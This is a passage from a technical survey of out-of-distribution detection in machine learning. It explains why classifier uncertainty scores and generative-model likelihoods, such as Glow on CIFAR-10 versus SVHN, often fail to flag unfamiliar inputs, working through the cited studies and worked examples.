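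They also suggest judging test inputs in batches. In the example with the flipped signs, a single point in one of the two occupied quadrants is no evidence against $P$, since half of all ID points fall there. Twenty points in a row in that quadrant would occur under $P$ only about once in a million. A batch can therefore reveal a shift that no single input reveals, but this doesn't help a system that must decide about each input before the next arrives.

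## Why classifier uncertainty misses unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's output already contains a measure of uncertainty, so a detector that reuses it needs neither a second model nor any OOD data. The simplest such detector is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Li and colleagues reject the whole approach but still describe MSP as highly competitive on recent benchmarks. It does very well on some pairs of datasets. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained an ordinary network on MNIST digits. MSP separated the digits from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with an AUROC of 0.972.

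These detectors rely on the hope that a classifier's uncertainty grows as inputs get further from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces this hope to 1992 experiments in which David MacKay found that Bayesian neural networks were uncertain in regions without training data.

### Scores built on doubt

The energy score keeps some information that the softmax discards. For logits $z_k$ it is

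$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

and a high value marks an input as unfamiliar. Logits of 4 and 0 give an MSP of 0.98, and so do logits of 14 and 10, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The energy scores are −4.02 and −14.02, so the second input counts as much more familiar.

Other methods use several networks. An ensemble consists of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights $\theta$ with a probability distribution $q(\theta)$, ideally the posterior, which combines a prior over the weights with evidence from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network with little compute by switching off random units at each prediction. These methods average the class probabilities over many networks, and a detector can also use the disagreement among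 the networks as a score.

Entropy makes this precise. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{predictive}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

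Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as when a picture is too blurred to classify. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, and the mutual information $\mathcal{I}(Y;\theta)$ measures it. Suppose two networks classify a picture as a cat or a dog. If both give each class a probability of one half, the predictive entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and all of it is aleatoric. If one network gives "cat" a probability of one and the other gives "dog" a probability of one, the average prediction and its entropy are the same as before, but all of the entropy is epistemic. A detector can use the epistemic part alone, on the assumption that networks which agree on ID inputs will disagree on OOD inputs.

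### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove that for a very common kind of network, the hope fails far from the data. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any given image, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as this pattern stays the same, every layer is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so the whole network is too:

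$$f(x) = Vx + a.$$

There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex polytopes and applies one affine map on each. This remains true with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The scaled input moves outward along a straight line. It cannot leave a convex region and come back later, and the number of regions is finite, so from some point on it stays in one region. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Its softmax probability is

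$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\langle v_{k^*}-v_k,\,x\rangle + a_k - a_{k^*}}},$$

which tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Two slopes can still tie in exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every $x$.

A one-dimensional example with two classes shows the effect on a detector. Let the gap between the two logits equal $x$, so that the confidence for positive $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. It is 0.73 at $x=1$ and 0.99995 at $x=10$. If all ID inputs lie between −3 and 3, none has a confidence above 0.953, so a detector that uses confidence ranks every input beyond 3 as more familiar than any ID input. A threshold that catches such inputs would also flag all the ID data, and the AUROC for separating the two groups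 is 0, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Rescaling the softmax does not help. Dividing all logits by a "temperature" of 10, a popular adjustment, only means that an input must be ten times as far away to get the same confidence. The energy score avoids the problem only in some directions. Far out, it is roughly $-\alpha$ times the largest logit slope, so it flags the input if all the logits fall but rates it as extremely familiar if even one rises.

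The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled up forever. They scaled up random noise and recorded the smallest factor at which each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, which at a factor of 8 sets about seven in eight pixel values to full brightness. Each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%. Training the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise, a form of outlier exposure, raised its median factor to 45, but enough scaling still produced high confidence.

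Hein and colleagues found even worse failures inside the valid range by changing each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to maximise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence. Average confidence on these images reached 1.000 and the AUROC fell to 0.035, although they showed no recognisable object. Unmodified noise had an AUROC of 0.827, so we can infer little about typical OOD images from the worst case. The same network's average confidence was lower on house numbers (0.80) than on its own test images (0.95), but the scores overlapped so much that the detector missed 78% of the house numbers when set to accept 95% of ID images.

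High confidence far away is a property of the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to a training point. If a unit's response to an input at distance $r$ from its training point is $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$, the value for pure guessing among $K$ classes, once the distance $r_{\min}$ to the nearest training point satisfies

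$$r_{\min}^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ measures how much the output weights differ between classes. For $K=10$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma=1$ and $A=100$, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Hein and colleagues call it a very important open problem to find a similar result for a class of neural networks.

### Ensembles and other uncertainty measures

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines four uncertainty scores: the MSP, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information. When a single feature grows without limit and the others stay unchanged, as might happen to one measurement in a patient's record, each score that applies to a single ReLU network or an ensemble of them converges to a fixed value. This holds even though the ensemble's members could become confident in different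 classes.

The proof assumes that, in the region where the growing input ends up, the matrix $V$ of each network has no zero entries, which means that every feature affects every logit. Ulmer and Cinà expect this assumption to hold for most inputs. It can fail where a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis of the growing feature, and it failed for about 6.3% of the points in one of their plots. They leave open whether the result extends to categorical features, which cannot grow without limit, or to the GELU, which is similar to the ReLU but smooth and is used in many language models.

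The fixed value can still be high. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and each assigns a probability approaching 1 to a single class as the input moves away. If all five favor the same class, the entropy and the mutual information both approach zero, as they do for the easiest ID inputs. If four favor one class and the fifth favors another, both scores approach 0.50, which may well be high enough to flag the input. In either case, the scores level off with distance. The theorem therefore shows that these scores cannot track how far away an input is, but not that they miss every distant input.

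Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models cannot detect OOD inputs reliably, though they concede that a diverse set of networks could in theory succeed. Their experiments on two interleaved crescents of points support both statements. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent with an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ.

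### Label uncertainty is not OOD uncertainty

Li and colleagues object that label uncertainty is not the same as being OOD. Their objection also applies to images of ordinary size and to networks that are not piecewise affine. The score can wrongly suggest that an ID image is OOD because it is hard to label, or that an OOD image is ID because it is easy to label.

Training does not correct this. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the usual training loss is an average over ID inputs, so it constrains the network's uncertainty only on those inputs. Li and colleagues show the consequence with a small network trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified many images of dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold can separate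 the two.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test of hard-to-label ID inputs on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from more than one class. A picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse has several correct labels, so a good classifier should spread its probability among them. They used human annotations to identify such pictures and ran five models on them, from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. Average uncertainty was much higher on these images than on other ID images. The detectors separated the multi-object images from ImageNet-OOD, the test set built to isolate new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

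The multi-label images are a selected subset, and the detectors did better on ImageNet as a whole. But ambiguous images also make detection worse in the full dataset. If a detector may flag only 5% of ID images, ambiguous images will make up much of that 5%, and the detector will miss OOD images on which the classifier is less uncertain.

The opposite error occurs with Textures, a dataset of surface patterns. On its "Striped" class, all the uncertainty scores that Li and colleagues tried with ImageNet models performed close to chance. The models were about as confident about stripes as about real ImageNet objects, perhaps because stripes help to identify some of those objects. This is again a selected case, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

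Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models against ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP missed 66.5% of OOD images on average, and the energy score, the entropy and the largest logit each missed over 60%. Better models missed fewer OOD images. With MSP, ResNet-18 missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD and 71% of Textures, while the largest vision transformer missed 56% and 48%.

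Across 54 models, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally also had a higher AUROC with MSP. Above about 75% accuracy, this relation weakened and the pre-training data mattered more. Some of the best results came from models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so these models had probably seen the "unfamiliar" images before. The general trend still counts against a strong reading of Li and colleagues' argument. Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, but they are often correlated, and the correlation tends to be stronger in better classifiers. However, a designer has no reason to expect the correlation on an untested pair of datasets.

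Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96.3%. On SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, every uncertainty score did no better than chance, missing at least 95% of inputs at 95% ID acceptance. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, Li and colleagues write that the scores missed more than 92% of inputs, but the rates in their detailed results are 83% to 88%.

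The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. This is a covariate shift, so high confidence is justified when the model still labels the captions correctly. The result confirms that confidence does not show which dataset an input came from. Whether the missed detections would cause any harm depends on BART's accuracy on the captions.

### What happens to epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate

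A score based on mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, so it avoids the problem with ambiguous images. If all plausible networks agree that a picture shows both a keyboard and a mouse, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the score ignores it. But Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels, and that it depends on the amount of training data in the wrong way. With unlimited ID data, the posterior collapses onto a single set of weights. No plausible networks are left to disagree, so the mutual information $\mathcal{I}(Y;\theta)$ is zero for every input, including OOD inputs, which can still occur.

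D'Angelo and Henning give a minimal version of the argument. Suppose only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, are possible, and they make different predictions for every input. A modest amount of ID data is enough to tell which one is right. After that, no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, however far it is from the data.

Li and colleagues checked the effect with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that used features from a ResNet-18. They used the Laplace approximation to give the classifier's weights a Gaussian distribution, which is centred on the trained weights and is narrow in directions where small changes to the weights would fit the data much worse. The Gaussian narrows as training data accumulate, because each example adds evidence about the weights. With more training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

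In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on networks trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores outperformed their ordinary counterparts. This fits the explanation above, because the posterior should still be wide with so little training data.

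This collapse does not always happen. In MNIST, the corner pixels are almost always black (zero). A weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on the output for any digit, so the data contain no information about the weight and its distribution stays as wide as the prior. An OOD image with a bright corner can then make the sampled networks disagree, no matter how many digits were in the training set. In the experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, all the features presumably varied across ID images, so there were no such weights. Whether the networks stay uncertain away from the data therefore depends on which functions the prior allows, and the Bayesian argument for uncertainty scores depends on choosing those functions well.

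### Priors that keep uncertainty high far away

Kristiadi and colleagues make that case for two-class ReLU networks. Let $\phi$ be the features that the network computes for an input, and give the weights of the last layer a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. To a good approximation, the averaged confidence is the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ evaluated at $|z|$, where

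$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary logit, which grows in proportion to distance. The standard deviation in the denominator eventually grows at the same rate, so the ratio levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence in the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

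where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. This is below 1 whenever that eigenvalue is positive. Only the last layer needs a distribution, which makes the method cheap. If the Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, the predicted labels also stay the same.

In the earlier example the logit gap was equal to $x$. Suppose it is instead $wx$, where the weight $w$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The confidence is then 0.70 at $x=1$ and 0.83 at $x=10$, and it never exceeds 0.832. This removes the overconfidence, but a detector would still rank the distant input as more familiar. The same thing happens in any ReLU network without constant terms in its layers. Confidence still rises along every line out from the origin on which the network favours a class, but to a lower ceiling. Detection works if the ceiling in the OOD directions is below the confidence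 of most ID inputs.

The ceiling also depends on the amount of data. A hundred times as much data would reduce the standard deviation of $w$ to about 0.1, and the confidence at $x=10$ would be 0.9998. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence falls steadily as the prior variance increases, so a designer can lower it by widening the prior. But confidence also falls for ID inputs, so they advise against making the prior as wide as possible.

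*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features to the model, so that the variance of the output grows with the cube of the distance $\delta$ instead of its square. The logit grows only in proportion to $\delta$, so $z$ shrinks like $\delta/\sqrt{\delta^3} = 1/\sqrt{\delta}$ and the confidence approaches one half. This removes the problem that Hein and colleagues found, and it takes little computation and works on networks that are already trained. But the guarantee applies in the limit of infinite distance, so it does not determine the uncertainty for an image of a house number, which lies in the same bounded range of pixel values as the training images.

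D'Angelo and Henning tested whether Bayesian uncertainty is suited to detection in the first place. Poor results with Bayesian networks have a ready excuse, which is that nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network. They got around this by using networks of infinite width. With suitable priors, such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions for which exact inference is possible in regression. A kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

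$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

with coefficients $\beta_i$ that depend on the data and on $x_*$.

Whether the variance rises on unfamiliar inputs depends on the kernel. The RBF kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2}$ falls off with distance. With this kernel, the first term of the variance is constant and the second resembles an estimate of the density of the training data, so uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density. For example, with one noise-free observation at $x=0$ and $l=1$, the variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at $x=1$ and 0.9999 at $x=3$. If the prior instead allows only straight lines through the origin, one noise-free observation at $x=1$ fixes the slope, and the variance is zero everywhere. Bayesian inference is exact in both cases, but only the RBF kernel gives a usable detector.

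Unlike the RBF kernel, the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network has a first term that varies from input to input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between the kernel's values and a distance. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, its uncertainty did not follow the data well. Networks of moderate width behaved much the same when they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but accurate, so a crude approximation does not explain the result. Replacing the ReLU with a cosine brought the kernel close to the RBF kernel, and the uncertainty then followed the data as desired. They claim this only for problems with few dimensions, and warn that the link between uncertainty and data density probably breaks down as the number of dimensions grows.

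They also ran the ReLU version on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain Fashion-MNIST picture. This proves that the two sets' uncertainty ranges overlap, but comparing only the extremes doesn't measure how many images fall in the overlap.

The prior over the weights matters as much as the architecture. In a one-dimensional example, two priors fit the data equally well but gave very different uncertainty away from it, so a designer cannot use accuracy on ID data to choose between them. Some methods let the designer specify the desired functions directly and then search for weights that produce them, but they enforce the specification only on a chosen set of inputs. To be sure of high uncertainty on OOD inputs, the designer would have to include them in that set, which D'Angelo and Henning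 compare to training on OOD data.

Even with a free choice of prior, detection conflicts with generalisation, because the knowledge that lets a model extrapolate also removes the uncertainty that a detector relies on. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a repeating pattern, once with the RBF kernel and once with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel reduced the average squared error on held-out data from 0.029 to 0.014, though with wide margins of error. But the model's uncertainty stayed low far beyond the range of the training data, which made it useless as a detector. If the pattern does continue, that low uncertainty is justified, and flagging those inputs would only discard good predictions.

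Because OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution, no collection of test datasets can cover them. D'Angelo and Henning therefore propose generating inputs for which the model's uncertainty is low and checking whether they resemble the training data. With the RBF kernel on toy data, the generated inputs did resemble the training data. But in a two-dimensional slice through the space of MNIST images, the points where the ReLU model was least uncertain were not necessarily digits.

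## Why generative models give high likelihood to unfamiliar data

A detector that flags images with a low likelihood under a density model needs no labels, so it does not confuse uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity. It was reasonable to expect this to work, because a density integrates to one and training therefore cannot raise it everywhere. If training raises the density around photographs of animals and vehicles, it must lower the density somewhere else, and photographs of house numbers seem an obvious place.

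### How a normalizing flow computes likelihood

A normalizing flow is a neural network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length, in such a way that one can recover $x$ exactly from $z$. Training pushes these vectors towards a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard normal. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

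The first term is high if $z$ is close to the origin. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Where $f$ stretches a lot, it maps a small neighbourhood of $x$ to a large region of $z$-space, which contains more probability. If $x$ is a single number and $f(x)=2x$, the density at $x=0$ is $2 \times 0.399 = 0.798$, which is correct for a normal distribution with standard deviation one half.

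RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, consist mainly of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ alone and replaces $b$ with

$$b' = \big(b + t(a)\big)\odot e^{s(a)},$$

where small neural networks compute the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ from $a$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Anyone who has $a$ and $b'$ can undo the step, and its volume term is just the sum of the entries of $s(a)$. Later layers split the image differently, so every pixel eventually changes.

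### Which pairings are inverted

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow models on several datasets and reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher likelihood. The model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values, the log-likelihood of an SVHN image is about 3,300 bits higher on average. The whole distribution of likelihoods is shifted, so a few odd images cannot explain the difference in averages. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report an AUROC below 0.10 for this pair, far worse than chance.

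Other pairs of datasets show the same pattern. Most of the results below are for Glow, but the result for ImageNet to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, is for a RealNVP model trained on small ImageNet images (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020, *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*).

| Pairing (ID to OOD) | Data with the higher likelihood |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | OOD (2.389 against 3.464 bits per dimension) |
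| Fashion-MNIST to MNIST | OOD (1.833 against 2.958) |
| CelebA to SVHN | OOD |
| ImageNet to SVHN | OOD, by a wide margin |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | OOD, by a modest margin |
| ImageNet to CelebA | OOD |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | ID |

The last row reverses the first pairing. A model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore not fix the detector, because it would break the pairings that work.

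Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. In the ordinary Glow model, the volume term accounted for the inversion, while the $p_Z$ term was slightly lower for house numbers. But the inversion remained in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. It also appeared in a PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, and in a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a compressed code. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

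### Low variance and low entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the result for the constant-volume version of Glow with a second-order approximation. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them in all three colour channels, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. If the log-density curves downwards from a central point, data that stay closer to that point have a higher log-likelihood on average. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that moving an image's pixels towards medium grey raises its likelihood.

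Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. It requires two quantities. The entropy $\mathbb{H}(Q) = -\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)]$ measures how spread out a distribution $Q$ with density $q$ is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x) - \log p_\theta(x)]$ measures how badly the model $P_\theta$ describes data from $Q$. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Rearranging these definitions gives the average log-likelihood of OOD data:

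$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}(Q).$$

The same holds for ID data with $P$ in place of $Q$. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap that a detector depends on:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = \underbrace{D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P)}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

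The detector works only if this gap is positive. The fit terms should increase the gap, because a model trained on $P$ should fit $P$ better than it fits $Q$. But if the OOD data have much lower entropy than the ID data, the entropy terms can outweigh the fit terms and make the gap negative.

This can happen even if the model is exact. Let the ID distribution be $N(0,I)$ in 100 dimensions and the OOD distribution $N(0,\,0.25I)$, a cloud with the same centre and half the width. With an exact model, $D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)=0$, and the other terms, in natural-log units (nats), are

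$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(25 - 100 + 100\ln 4\big) \approx 31.8, \qquad \mathbb{H}(Q)-\mathbb{H}(P) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100 \ln 4 \approx -69.3.$$

The gap is −37.5 nats, so the OOD data have the higher likelihood on average. A direct calculation gives the same gap. The log-density under $P$ is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. Without the constant, it averages −50 for ID points and −12.5 for OOD points.

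OOD data can have a higher average log-likelihood without most individual OOD inputs scoring above ID inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the OOD average is higher by $\mu$, and the variances of the two datasets' log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, then a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random ID input with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 53.1 and $\mu^2$ is 1,406, so the AUROC is at most 0.04, and its true value is much closer to zero.

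The example also reproduces the asymmetry between the two directions. When the model is trained on the narrow cloud and tested on the wide one, the KL divergence contributes +80.7 nats and the entropy difference +69.3, so the average log-likelihood is 150 nats higher for the ID data than for the OOD data.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of image datasets, which is hard in high dimensions, but the difference can be roughly estimated from figures reported by Nalisnick and colleagues. A Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, and one trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 on the same data. Using the wrong model therefore adds only 0.33 bits per dimension, which is the part of the likelihood gap that helps the detector. CIFAR-10 images take 1.41 more bits per dimension under their own model than house numbers do under theirs. If both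 models fit their own data equally well, this is the entropy difference, and it is over four times as large as the increase from using the wrong model.

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy account using Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. They added random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the AUROC was close to 1 for both models. The decomposition predicts this result, but noise may also make the house numbers less like the training images, so the experiment does not isolate the entropy term. Adding noise in this way can help diagnose the failure, but it cannot be used for detection because it requires knowing in advance which images are OOD.

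A related explanation concerns intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can vary an image and still get an image of the same kind. For example, a model on the unit square might spread nearly all its probability evenly but place one thousandth of it in a strip one millionth wide. The density is about 1,000 in the strip and about 1 elsewhere, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from the strip. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), the same thing happens with simple OOD images in generative models. The density at these images is high, but they have so few directions of variation that the probability around them is tiny. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate house numbers even though it gives them such high likelihood. As evidence, the paper reports that a detector using both the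 likelihood and an estimate of intrinsic dimension does much better than one using the likelihood alone. This supports the explanation only weakly, because other measures of simplicity might help in the same way.

### Local pixel patterns

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers to find out why a network trained on animals and vehicles assigns such high likelihood to house numbers, which the points above don't explain. A large scale $s$ raises the likelihood through the volume term, which is the sum of the entries of $s$. But it also pushes $z$ away from the origin, which lowers the likelihood, unless the shift $t$ has already cancelled most of $b$. A layer can therefore produce a high likelihood if it can predict the pixels in $b$ from the pixels in $a$.

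In the usual checkerboard split, each pixel in $b$ has neighbours in $a$. Nearby pixels tend to have similar colours in any photograph, so a layer can predict $b$ without information about what the picture shows. The layers of a RealNVP model trained on Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing also predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict, which is consistent with the high likelihoods of house numbers and uniform images.

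Kirichenko and colleagues found another shortcut when they split the images into a top half and a bottom half. The second layer of their model, which was trained only on clothing, predicted the top half of a digit almost perfectly from the bottom half. The bottom half of a digit doesn't normally contain enough information for this, even for a model trained on digits, but the first layer had encoded information about the top half there, and the second layer decoded it. This shortcut works on digits as well as on clothing.

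Blocking these shortcuts helped, which is good evidence that they matter. One change forced the networks inside the coupling layers to pass information through a small number of units. With 50 units or fewer, the likelihood of MNIST digits fell well below that of Fashion-MNIST images, whose likelihood stayed the same. For models trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, the same change narrowed the gap, but the SVHN house numbers still had slightly higher likelihood than the CelebA faces.

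In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. With CelebA or SVHN as the ID data, the AUROC was close to 1 for both OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, it was only 0.73. That is a large improvement on the result for pixels, but the classifier learned its features from a large labelled dataset that includes much more than the ID images.

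### Whether the model or the true density is at fault

In the 100-dimensional example, ID points are about 10 units from the origin and OOD points about 5. The ID density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume nearby that the ID distribution almost never produces a point as close as 5 units. According to the typical-set account, house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 in the same way, so the true CIFAR-10 density is high at house numbers and the high likelihoods are accurate. On this view, house numbers are OOD because they lie outside the typical set, which is the set of inputs whose log-density is close to the ID average.

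Zhang and colleagues reject this account and attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error. They consider it reasonable, but untestable, to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports. If they do, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every SVHN image, and an exact model would separate the datasets perfectly. In the decomposition, $D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ would then be infinite and outweigh any difference in entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derive their result for distributions with the same support, but concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, since models do not assign SVHN images a density of zero.

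Zhang and colleagues also object that if the supports overlap, no detector could be free of error, and a wrong model could detect unfamiliar data better than the right one. To demonstrate the second problem, they treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The new model fitted worse (3.67 against 3.45 bits per dimension) but detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. These consequences are odd, but they do not refute the typical-set account. In the 100-dimensional example, the supports overlap completely, yet a detector that flags every point within 7 units of the origin makes almost no mistakes.

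Their remaining objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75 is tossed 100 times, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The sequence of 100 heads is not among them, although it is $3^{25}$ (about 850 billion) times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. So the size and probability of the typical set do not explain why a detector should flag the most likely sequence.

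Flows generate good images, which seems hard to reconcile with the estimation-error account, in which they are badly wrong about house numbers. Zhang and colleagues use a small calculation to show that both can be true. Suppose there are a million ID inputs, all equally likely, and 100 OOD inputs. A model takes a ten-thousandth of the total probability from the ID inputs and divides it equally among the OOD inputs. Each OOD input now has probability $10^{-6}$, slightly more than any ID input has left, yet 9,999 of 10,000 samples from the model are still ID inputs. The model's average log-likelihood on ID data is −13.8156, compared with −13.8155 for the exact distribution.

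This calculation connects the estimation-error and entropy accounts. The error is the probability misplaced on OOD inputs, and the difference in entropy determines how small that error can be and still give them higher likelihood than ID inputs. In the example there are 10,000 times as many ID inputs as OOD inputs, so about one ten-thousandth suffices. The Glow figures above suggest an entropy difference of roughly 4,300 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If probability were spread as evenly as in the example, a total of about $2^{-4300}$ on house numbers would cause the inversion, and no test of sample quality or held-out likelihood could detect an error that small.

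The training objective does little to penalise a model for giving high likelihood to unfamiliar data. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with a bounded density, another model exists that has the same density at every training image and an arbitrarily high density at any finite set of other images. Both models have the same training likelihood, so which one training produces depends on the architecture and the optimiser. They also trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and these flows separated the two. Zhang and colleagues got the same result with a PixelCNN++, without lowering the likelihood of the ID data. Models that separate the datasets therefore exist, but ordinary training on ID data does not produce them.

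### Whether better models detect better

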